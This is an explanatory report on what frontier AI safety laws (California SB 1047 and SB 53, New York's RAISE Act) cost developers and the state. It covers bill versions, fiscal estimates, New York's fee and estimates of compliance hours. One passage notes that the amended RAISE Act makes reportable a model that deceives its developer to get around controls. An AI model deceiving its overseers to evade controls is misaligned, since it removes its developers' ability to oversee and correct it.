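# What Frontier AI Safety Laws in California and New York Cost Developers: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

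## The three bills and what counts as a compliance cost

Frontier AI safety laws typically require companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models to write down how they test for catastrophic risks, publish part of what they find, and report serious incidents to the state. California enacted such a law, SB 53, in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three bills apply, in some form, to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A general-purpose model above that threshold is a frontier model.

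Legislatures, business groups, policy researchers and developers have made very different claims about what compliance costs. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they estimated costs for different drafts of the bills and meant different things by "cost".

### How the bills changed

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which both houses passed in late August 2024. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety framework (which the bill called a "safety and security protocol") and the means to shut the model down completely before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, meaning roughly mass casualties or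 at least $500 million in damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records on them for seven years. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE has this requirement, so a cost estimate that includes it does not apply to either law.

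Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis *CalCompute* (2025), he agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025.

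Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. At the July hearing, the committee toughened it by adding yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. It also added a $100 million revenue floor to spare startups. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill over renewed objections from the technology industry.

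By September 2025, lawmakers had removed the audit requirement from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists about a dozen changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers raised the revenue floor to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

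New York state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. An early draft included an independent auditor, whistleblower rules and penalties that could reach 5 to 15% of total compute costs, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Legislators removed the audit and the whistleblower section before passing the bill in June. They removed the audit because of concerns about its cost and effectiveness, and the whistleblower section because Bores's office believed that New York labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in it, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

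New York governors can bargain over a bill after it passes. The governor signs the original text, and the legislature then passes a second bill, a "chapter amendment", with the agreed changes. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with RAISE, signing the original on 19 December 2025. The legislature finished passing the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, by the chronology in Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amendment repealed the December text outright and replaced it with an article modelled closely on SB 53. (The December text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a plain count was 19 March, so for about a week it may technically have been in force.)

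### Duties by version

The table follows the bill texts, except in the July 2025 column, which relies on the Assembly committee's two analyses because the committee's amendments changed the printed bill. The text of SB 53 as enacted comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The text of RAISE as passed comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the amended text comes from the bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

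| | SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | SB 53, July 2025, with committee amendments | SB 53, enacted September 2025 | RAISE, passed June 2025 and signed December 2025 | RAISE, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100M in compute; fine-tuned versions from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10M | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100M in yearly revenue | All frontier developers; the heavier duties only for large ones | Developers with a frontier model and over $100M in total compute spending on such models | All frontier developers; the heavier duties only for large ones |
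| Safety framework | In place before training; redacted copy public | Public, with capability thresholds | Public; large developers only; yearly review | In place before deployment; redacted copy public; yearly review | Public; large developers only; yearly review |
| Transparency report | None; yearly signed compliance statement to the Attorney General | For each new or substantially modified model, with risk-assessment results | For each new or substantially modified model; large developers add risk summaries | None; developers keep test records that outsiders could replicate | For each new or substantially modified model; large developers add risk summaries |
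| Audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Developer discloses whether it has one | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None | None |
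| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations involving harm or imminent risk; also damages | Up to $10M | Up to $1M per violation | Up to $10M, then $30M | Up to $1M, then $3M; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Government fees | None in the legislative digest | None listed | None | None | Pro rata share of the oversight office's costs |

RAISE as passed and RAISE as signed share a column because they are the same text. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) marks the Assembly's B print as the text enacted on 19 December, and the March amendment identifies the law it repeals by the numbers of that print and the matching Senate print. Neither print mentions an auditor, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* is wrong to list a yearly independent audit among the duties in the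 law that Hochul signed.

The firm's summary combines the compute threshold of the signed text, the penalties of the negotiated text, and an audit of the kind that legislators had removed before June, probably because three versions got mixed up. National Law Review makes a similar error by including a ban on retaliation against employees, which the signed text also lacks. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* avoids the problem by stating that it covers the negotiated terms and not the signed ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* makes a smaller error about the California bill, describing whistleblower protection for "employees or contractors" although the bill no longer protected contractors by September.

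The amended RAISE Act does not require an audit either. Davis Wright Tremaine's later guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), lists no such requirement. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year, which suggests that they don't already have to. The New York State Assembly (2026) printed its own version in July.

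### Why the version matters

Audits are the clearest case. SB 1047 would have required developers to pay an auditor every year from 2026. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would not have required this until 2030, and SB 53 and RAISE as they now stand do not require it at all. An estimate with large audit fees may therefore be sound for the bill it was based on but useless for the law that passed.

SB 1047 changed considerably in its last months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analyzed the bill in June 2024, when it required audits from 2028 and created a Frontier Model Division that would charge fees to cover its costs. The digest of the August text mentions neither the division nor the fees, and the start of audits had moved up from 2028 to 2026. The cost of SB 1047 therefore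 depends on the version, and it isn't obvious which version would cost more.

Coverage rules determine what each company must do as well as how many companies are covered. A hypothetical developer with $200 million in yearly revenue and one frontier model would have had every duty in the July version of SB 53, including audits. Under the enacted version, it must publish a short transparency report (with details such as release date, languages and intended uses), report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it does not need a safety framework. Under RAISE as signed, it would have had the full set of duties if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and none otherwise, regardless of its revenue.

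The cost of a reporting duty can change even if its deadline doesn't. RAISE kept its 72-hour deadline from June 2025 to March 2026, but the events that trigger it are now much rarer. The signed text counted unauthorized use of a model, or the critical failure of a technical control, when it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended text mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe to have occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies will therefore spend fewer hours on reports, though they still need someone watching for reportable events.

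Some differences in wording also have costs that are hard to guess. California requires a framework that "describes how" a large frontier developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" it "handles" the same ten. A lawyer might read New York's wording as requiring a longer document, or as making little difference.

### Five things called "cost"

State spending is what government agencies pay to run a law. It covers staff to receive incident reports, lawyers to enforce the duties, and, under SB 53, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, if the state funds it. A legislature's fiscal analysis estimates this spending. Developers pay for it only as taxpayers, except that New York will charge large frontier developers a pro rata share of what its oversight office spends.

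Direct compliance cost is what a developer pays to meet its duties under a law, in staff time, outside fees and government charges. It includes work the developer was already doing before the law existed. Incremental cost counts only what the developer would not have paid without the law, so it is measured against a baseline of what the developer does voluntarily or under other laws. SB 53 includes a finding by California's legislature that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, so the direct cost could be much higher than the incremental cost. People who ask what a law costs a company usually want the incremental figure, which is harder to get because it requires knowing what the company would have done without the law.

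Expected penalties and liability are the chance of a violation multiplied by what it would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer estimates a 2% chance each year of one violation at the maximum first penalty. The expected penalty would be $20,000 a year under SB 53, and would have been $200,000 under RAISE as signed. SB 1047's penalties were 10% and 30% of the cost of training compute. At the bill's $100 million floor, they would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as RAISE's original flat amounts, but for a $1 billion training run they would have been ten times larger. However, SB 1047 reserved those percentages for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53's $1 million penalty can apply to a missing document.

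Penalties are costs of breaking the law, so adding the maximum penalty to a compliance budget treats the company as both obeying the law and breaking it. Even a careful company faces some risk of penalties, though, because it can violate a vague duty by honest mistake. Under both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large frontier developer also commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, so promising more in the framework increases its legal risk.

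Indirect losses include companies moving away, delayed launches and investment going to another state. Estimating them requires a theory of how companies would respond to the law. An exposure figure, such as the total payroll of a state's AI industry, measures what might be at risk. To turn it into a predicted loss, an analyst must multiply it by the share that would leave because of the law. The analyst must also justify that share, particularly in New York, where the law applies to frontier models that operate even partly in the state, wherever the developer has its offices.

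### Calculating incremental cost

For a single developer in a single year, the calculation is:

> incremental cost = sum over duties of [(hours × hourly rate + outside fees) × share not already done] + government charges

To show what each term means, suppose a state requires every large frontier developer to file a yearly summary of the safety training it gives its staff.

*Hours* are the staff time the filing takes, including review by managers, say 40. For duties that recur within a year, *hours* are the time per occasion multiplied by the number of occasions. The real laws include such duties. A developer must produce a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, and must send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months unless it arranges another schedule. Two companies with equally efficient compliance teams can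 therefore have quite different totals because one releases more models.

*Hourly rate* is what an hour of staff time costs the company, including salary, benefits and overhead. At $150 an hour, the staff time in this example costs $6,000. *Outside fees* go to lawyers, auditors or consultants. Here a law firm charges $4,000 to check the filing, which brings the total to $10,000.

*Share not already done* runs from 0, for a company that already does everything the duty requires, to 1, for a company that does none of it. If the developer already publishes a training summary that covers 70% of the content, the share is 0.3 and the new work costs $3,000. *Government charges* are added after the multiplication, because earlier good practice doesn't reduce them. A $500 filing fee brings the incremental cost to $3,500. The direct compliance cost of the same duty is $10,500, which is also correct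 but includes the work the developer already does.

The share is the weakest term in the formula because it applies one number to both staff time and outside fees, which can mislead. A company may have drafted most of a document for its own purposes without paying a lawyer to check it against a statute. If the whole legal review is new, the hypothetical duty costs $1,800 in staff time, $4,000 in legal fees and the $500 charge, or $6,300 in total, nearly double the first estimate. A careful estimate would use separate shares for staff time and outside fees.

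Strictly speaking, the share should also compare the duty with what the developer would have done that year without the law, and last year's practice is only a guide to that. The law costs a company more than its record suggests if it was about to stop publishing its test results, and less if it was about to expand its safety testing.

The baseline should also include other laws, so a law's estimated cost depends on which laws are counted first. A developer that already complies with SB 53 has written most of what the amended RAISE Act requires. For that developer, RAISE adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a disclosure statement about ownership and contacts, the pro rata assessment, and perhaps some detail in the framework. Measured against a baseline with neither law, RAISE looks about as expensive as SB 53, but adding the two figures together would count the same framework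 twice.

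## State fiscal analyses and the New York fee

Most official dollar figures for these bills come from fiscal analyses, which measure state spending, not developers' costs. In New York, though, the largest developers will have to cover part of that spending.

### How a California committee prices a bill

A California bill that would cost the state a significant sum has to pass an appropriations committee in each house. Committee staff ask the agencies that would get new work under the bill how many positions and what contracts and equipment they would need. Each agency also tells the committee whether it could "absorb" the work, meaning do it with its existing staff and money.

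The staff then add costs that depend on unpredictable events, such as lawsuits under the new law. They list some of these as "cost pressures", the committee's term for demand for state money that a bill creates without requiring the state to provide it. For example, if a law brings more cases to court, they would go to existing judges and courtrooms, but the courts may later ask for a bigger budget.

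The committee has to decide whether the state can afford the bill, so the analysis assigns each line to a state fund, usually the General Fund, which holds most of California's tax revenue. Private costs, such as a developer's payroll, are missing mainly because no state fund pays them.

Whether a state fiscal analysis includes a cost depends on who pays it, regardless of the work involved. AB 1018, another California bill, would have set rules for automated systems that make important decisions about people. According to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*, the State Water Resources Control Board expected the bill to cost it millions of dollars, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's report covered costs of this kind. The report would not have listed the same expenses for a private company.

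Agencies estimate private costs later, if at all, when they write regulations under the new law. California's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency that proposes a regulation to describe the costs a representative business would incur in complying. If the expected economic impact exceeds $50 million in a year, the agency must prepare a much fuller assessment. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act requires a regulatory impact statement that estimates what regulated parties would spend to start and continue complying, and explains the method behind the estimate. An agency that cannot determine the full cost must give its best estimate and explain why it cannot provide a complete one.

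These statements estimate the cost of a regulation, so they usually include only what the regulation adds to the statute. Most of SB 53's duties, such as a large developer's duty to publish a safety framework, apply without any regulation. California may therefore never produce an official estimate of what the law costs companies. If the state did regulate the format of incident reports, for example, the cost statement would cover the new format but not the framework.

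### The August 2025 estimate for SB 53

The most detailed official estimate for any of the three bills comes from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), which heard SB 53 on 20 August 2025. Its staff estimated the cost of the bill as amended in July.

**Department of Justice.** The department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The ongoing amount is $250,000 a year per position, with the consultants included. California's fiscal year starts in July and the bill would have taken effect in January, so the first-year figure probably covers half a year of the same work plus some setup. The department told the committee that it would need new money to cover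 all of these costs.

The Government Operations Agency estimated $2.5 million for CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. This would have paid for contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage a consortium and write a report by 1 January 2027, but not for any computers. The agency expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was short, and could not give the committee a breakdown. The committee's own estimate ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. The low end was well below the agency's figure, perhaps because the committee's staff had no breakdown to check that figure against. Travel and other expenses for the consortium's unpaid members would have added between a few thousand dollars and the low tens of thousands.

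The committee expected "unknown but potentially significant" pressure on the state to pay for running CalCompute if the University of California hosted it, with private donations covering some of the cost. This could well be the largest item on the list, since operating a computing cluster costs far more than planning one.

**Labor Commissioner.** The cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules was also unknown, and would have depended on the number of violations and the work each required. The committee noted that the bill didn't clearly assign this enforcement to anyone, and that the Department of Justice might do some of it.

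**Courts.** The committee gave no total here either, but it put the cost of running a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour. At that rate, a ten-day trial with six hours in session each day would cost about $60,000. Because the bill covers only a handful of companies, the courts would become a major expense only if there were an unusual amount of litigation.

The items with dollar figures total $5.6 million through June 2027 ($3.1 million for the Department of Justice and $2.5 million for CalCompute) and $2 million a year after that. The CalCompute money doesn't belong in an estimate of the cost of regulating AI developers, because it would pay for a research facility included in the same bill.

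### The estimate after the September amendments

Two weeks after the hearing, lawmakers rewrote much of the bill whose cost the committee had estimated. Incident reports would go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead of the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice. The rewrite also dropped the audits, so the Attorney General would no longer receive summaries from auditors. The Attorney General also lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology would send the legislature recommended changes every year.

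The Appropriations Committee's revised figures appear in an analysis for the Assembly floor by a committee consultant, Bennett (2025), in *Senate Third Reading*.

| State body | August estimate, for the July draft | September estimate, for the amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1M in the first year, then $2M a year | Unknown; at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires enforcement staff |
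| Cal OES | Nothing | Possibly the low millions a year, plus setup and IT costs |
| Department of Technology | Nothing | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year |
| Government Operations Agency (CalCompute plan) | $2.5M in total | $2.5M in total |
| University of California | Unknown | Unknown |
| Labor Commissioner | Unknown | Unknown |
| Courts | Unknown; about $1,000 per courtroom hour | Unknown; about $1,000 per courtroom hour |

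The revised figures are less precise. The Department of Justice based its August estimate on a count of positions, whereas the September estimate for Cal OES is a rough range that depends on how many people the office needs. Still, the state's annual cost doesn't seem to have fallen. Most of the Department of Justice's $2 million went away, but Cal OES might need about as much for similar work, and the Department of Technology had a new annual task.

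Removing the audits and raising the revenue floor made the bill considerably cheaper for developers. The audit requirement had added little to the state's estimate, because developers would have hired and paid the auditors, while the Attorney General's staff would have read short summaries. A legislature can therefore remove what may be the most expensive duty in a bill without changing the fiscal analysis much, so the size of a fiscal estimate is a poor guide to what companies will pay.

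In its analysis of the amended bill, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the August estimate, including the eight positions at the Department of Justice. But the bill had already moved the department's work to Cal OES, which the office had correctly described a few pages earlier as the body that would set up incident reporting. The Senate's papers therefore attach the $2 million figure to the final version of SB 53, even though the committee calculated it for the July draft.

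The 2026–27 state budget would be better evidence than either estimate, because by then Cal OES had begun receiving reports and would have known how many people it needed. But no amount for SB 53 has been found in that budget, so California's actual spending on the law is unclear.

### What SB 1047 would have cost the state

The only figure for SB 1047 is second-hand. Gillmore (2024), in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate*, reported in August 2024 that Assembly Appropriations Committee staff expected the bill to cost up to $10 million a year. The total could be higher if the state needed more people to oversee the rules, and court costs would depend on how much litigation followed.

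A comparison with SB 53 depends on what the $10 million would have paid for, and SB 1047's oversight body kept changing. An early text of the bill placed a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications of compliance and published summaries of its findings. Its fees would have gone into a dedicated fund for the legislature to appropriate. Lawmakers then moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed putting it under a new Board of Frontier Models.

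The Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 15 August 2024 with amendments that removed the division, gave some of its work to the Government Operations Agency, and kept the board. The final text of *SB 1047* would have required the agency to issue regulations, including updates to the definition of a covered model, by January 2027 and every year after that. The board would have had to approve them.

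The $10 million estimate was already public on the day the committee approved these changes, so it was most likely based on a version of the bill that still included the division. Removing the division probably lowered the cost, though the agency would still have needed staff to write regulations every year. There is no known revised estimate for the final bill.

The Senate's estimate is also missing. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 on 6 May 2024 to place the bill on its suspense file, where the committee holds bills with significant costs and decides on them together. The vote indicates that the committee expected SB 1047 to cost more than a trivial amount, but it does not show how much.

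I wouldn't put much weight on the ratio of $10 million to $2 million, which implies that SB 1047 would have cost California five times as much to run as SB 53.

The $10 million figure was an upper limit, and the $2 million figure was one department's expected spending. Both were for drafts that lawmakers later changed. Early versions of SB 1047 would have let the state recover money from developers through fees, whereas under SB 53 taxpayers cover the state's full cost.

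### The price of a full regulator

A proposed ballot measure would create a more powerful regulator, the California AI Safety Commission. The commission would register frontier AI companies, review their plans for preventing harm and certify those plans every year. It could also investigate companies, issue emergency orders and in some cases delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities. In a letter of 20 January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that the commission would probably cost the state "tens of millions of dollars annually".

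That is perhaps ten times what California expected to spend on SB 53. Most of the gap presumably comes from the kind of staff needed. Cal OES receives documents and passes on what it learns, without having to decide whether a company's safety plan is good enough. The commission would have to make that judgment, and the analysts expected it to need technical AI experts, rule writers and auditors. They also warned that the cost would depend on how many companies the measure covered and how the commission used its powers.

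Companies would pay nearly all of the commission's costs through registration fees, yearly assessments and penalties. The assessments could reach 0.5% of a company's revenue from California, or in some cases would depend on its research spending in the state. At the full rate, a company with $2 billion in California revenue would owe $10 million a year. Ten such companies would owe $100 million, more than the commission seems likely to need, so the actual rate might be well below the maximum. If the first registration fees didn't cover startup costs, the state could lend the commission up to $10 million, which it would repay with interest.

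The analysts also wrote in the letter that some companies might respond by changing their research or investment in California, which would affect state and local tax revenue, but they called this uncertain and did not estimate the amount. They considered companies' own losses only for their effect on tax revenue.

### New York's oversight office

New York legislators attach a sponsor's memo to each bill that includes a section on fiscal implications. No dollar figure for RAISE has been found in such a memo, so there is no New York counterpart to the California estimates.

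The amended law gives the work to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director responsible for the law's rollout. The article gives no budget for the office, and no published figure has surfaced elsewhere.

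DIGIT's duties give a rough idea of its budget. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says DIGIT must receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and keep the summaries confidential. From January 2028 it must also report to the governor and legislature and recommend any changes to the law. In California, Cal OES and the Department of Technology share similar work, which legislative staff thought might cost the low millions a year. DIGIT must also register developers and collect money from them, and it can write regulations that add reporting duties. A budget in the low millions would be a reasonable but rough guess.

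On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of RAISE and other AI safety laws, and was hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The unit's staff work for her office rather than DIGIT, so the state's total spending on RAISE will be higher than DIGIT's budget.

### Registering and paying the fee

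Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and they must register by 1 January 2027. The statute, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without having a current statement on file "and paying the required share". Because payment is a condition of all three activities, DIGIT has more leverage than an ordinary creditor.

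The statement looks cheap to prepare. The company gives its business names and the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or has done so in the past five years. According to the copy of the statute in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A private AI company that frequently raises money may have to refile more often, because a funding round can create a new 5% owner.

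The $1,000-a-day fine for a missing statement also applies to false information that a developer leaves uncorrected. DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the fine, which would total $365,000 over a full year. EconoTimes reports that DIGIT can also penalize certain violations of the payment rules.

Only large frontier developers pay the fee. The $500 million revenue test in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* counts all revenue, including affiliates' revenue and revenue unrelated to AI. A small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would therefore have to pay, while an independent laboratory with $400 million in revenue would not. The independent laboratory would still have to report critical safety incidents to the same office, so the large companies' fees pay for some of the work that smaller companies create.

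It is not entirely clear which expenses developers will share. Cybersecurity Law Report describes a pro rata assessment that covers the department's cost of administering the disclosure obligations. Read narrowly, that could mean little more than keeping the register. EconoTimes describes the assessments more broadly, as funding for state oversight. The difference could be large, because a register of a few companies might need one or two people, while DIGIT's other duties require analysts, lawyers and secure computer systems. Wiley Rein's otherwise detailed summary of the law doesn't mention the fee.

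"Pro rata" means that each company pays a proportion of the total, but it doesn't specify what the proportion is based on. Suppose, hypothetically, that DIGIT had to recover $3 million from three developers with revenues of $1 billion, $9 billion and $90 billion. If they split it equally, each would pay $1 million. If they split it by revenue, they would pay $30,000, $270,000 and $2.7 million. The number of payers also matters, since a fourth developer would reduce each equal share to $750,000.

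No published formula for the AI assessment has surfaced, but the department already bills licensed cryptocurrency companies for supervision. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, part of their yearly bill depends on the value of the currency they hold for customers and the number of transactions they carried out in New York the year before. The department sorts companies into small, medium and large on each measure.

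A similar system for AI would need different measures, and the likely candidates would give quite different results. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of how much work a company creates for DIGIT. The number of frontier models or reports filed would track the workload more closely. But basing the fee on either might give companies a small reason to release fewer models or report less, even though the law is meant to encourage reporting.

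If the department sets the formula by regulation, it would ordinarily have to publish a regulatory impact statement estimating what companies will pay. That estimate would be the first official figure for any part of RAISE's cost to developers. No such statement has been found so far, so developers registering in December 2026 have no published amount to budget for.

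## Estimates of the hours developers would need

The state fiscal analyses leave out the staff time developers spend on compliance. Regulators usually express that time in burden hours, the working hours they expect a company to need to comply with a rule. Neither California nor New York appears to have published a burden-hour estimate for any of the three bills. A policy analyst produced one for the RAISE Act in June 2025 by asking language models to read the bill.

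### Rinehart's estimate for RAISE

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) asked several leading AI models how many hours a frontier model company would need to comply with New York's bill. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Rinehart argued against the bill in the article, and he writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation.

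He described the first-year burden as "effectively requiring a full-time employee". A full-time job at 40 hours a week is 2,080 hours a year, so his range is about half a job to one and a third jobs in the first year, and about an eighth to three quarters of a job in later years. A developer probably couldn't meet the duties by hiring one person, though, because the work requires lawyers, engineers, security staff and executives, each for a few days or weeks.

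The article's text gives only the lowest and highest answers, not each model's answer. The two ends of a range may therefore come from different models, and a reader can't tell how uncertain any single model's answer was.

Rinehart also described an outdated version of the bill. His article lists regular outside audits, whistleblower protections, and penalties of 5% of compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, as in the bill's early draft. A later print from the New York State Legislature, S. 6953-A, kept the audits and whistleblower protections but capped the penalties at $10 million and $30 million.

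The models may not have been given the same draft that the article describes. Either way, their estimates are for a bill at least two versions older than the law that takes effect in January 2027. The final law lacks some of the early drafts' duties and adds others, so the 2025 estimates don't apply to it and could be too high or too low.

### A breakdown by duty

*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unsigned document made with Anthropic's model Claude, estimates the hours by dividing the bill into eight groups of duties and giving each a range. It carries a notice that its content is "user-generated and unverified".

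It is safer to treat the document as an example of the method, though it could be one of Rinehart's own runs. It is written from the point of view of a compliance officer at a frontier model company, much like the role he gave the models in an earlier test, and its highest figure for later years is 1,600 hours, the same as his. However, its highest first-year figure is 2,800 hours rather than his 2,810, it cites different penalties from his article, and it doesn't mention him.

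Its source is easier to identify because the section numbers, the $10 million and $30 million penalties, and the fine of $10,000 per employee for retaliation all match S. 6953-A. The last column of the table compares that version with the bill that passed in June 2025, using the text from the New York State Senate.

| Group of duties | First-year hours | Hours in each later year | Still in the bill as passed? |
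|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 400–600 | 80–120 | Yes |
| Record keeping, including test records | 200–300 | 100–150 | Yes |
| Publishing the framework and sending it to the state | 150–200 | 60–80 | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | 300–400 | 200–280 | No |
| Incident reports | 100–150 | 50–80 | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | 200–250 | 60–80 | No |
| Legal and compliance systems | 400–500 | 200–250 | Mostly |
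| Duties before training, for companies about to become large developers | 150–200 | 50–75 | No |
| **Sum of the eight groups** | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 | |
| **Total stated in the document** | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 | |
| **Sum without the three dropped groups** | 1,250–1,750 | 490–680 | |

The stated totals are wrong. The first-year tasks within each group add up correctly, but the eight groups add up to 200 hours less than the stated first-year total. The stated total for later years is 400 to 485 hours too high, roughly 50% more than the sum of its parts. The model may have written a plausible total without adding up the numbers. If Rinehart's ceiling of 1,600 hours came from this answer, it should have been 1,115, unless another model gave a higher figure.

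Even the correct sum is too high for most companies the bill would have covered, because it includes hours for the duties before training. Those duties applied only to a company that was not yet a large developer, so an established one would have spent no time on them. The document marks the hours for these duties "if applicable".

Removing the three groups of duties that legislators dropped before passage cuts the first-year hours by about a third and the later hours by nearly 40%. S. 6953-A would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, but the bill as passed had no such clause. Removing the 150 to 200 hours for reviewing and revising contracts as well lowers the first-year total to between 1,100 and 1,550 hours.

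Some of the document's guesses look high, such as the 40 to 50 hours for posting workplace notices about whistleblower rights and documenting that they are up, which is at least a full work week. Others look low, such as the 80 to 120 hours for the initial documentation of a developer's safety tests. The bill required enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and a developer that runs dozens of them on each model could easily spend longer. The document never states how large the company is or how many models it has, so readers can't adjust the figures for a particular developer.

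The blogger Zvi went through the passed bill clause by clause in *RTFB the RAISE Act*. He supported the bill and thought the extra cost would be "a tiny fraction of overall costs" for the few companies it covered. He gave no estimate in hours, but he wrote a two-sentence sample incident report to show how short one could be. In it, a company reports that someone gained unauthorized access to a model, which has made the company more worried about future access.

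The Claude document estimates that the same duty would take 100 to 150 hours in the first year. The two views are compatible because they cover different work. Writing the report might take minutes, but the company must first notice the event and decide whether it provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and its lawyers will probably want to check the answer, all within 72 hours. Most of the estimated hours are for setting up procedures and training staff to meet that deadline.

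### The method on three earlier rules

Rinehart had tried the method three months earlier, in March 2025, on rules that already had official estimates. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and asked how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in each later year.

Two of the rules were California privacy regulations. One requires businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal information. The other requires them to tell consumers when software makes significant decisions about them, and to let them opt out. Economists working for the state had estimated 120 hours for the risk assessment after talking with people in industry. They had estimated 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time for the rule on automated decisions, based on their own understanding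 of what the regulation added.

The third rule, from the US Department of Commerce, would have required AI developers to report to the government every quarter. The table gives the first-year hours per company.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | Within 400–580 | Within 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
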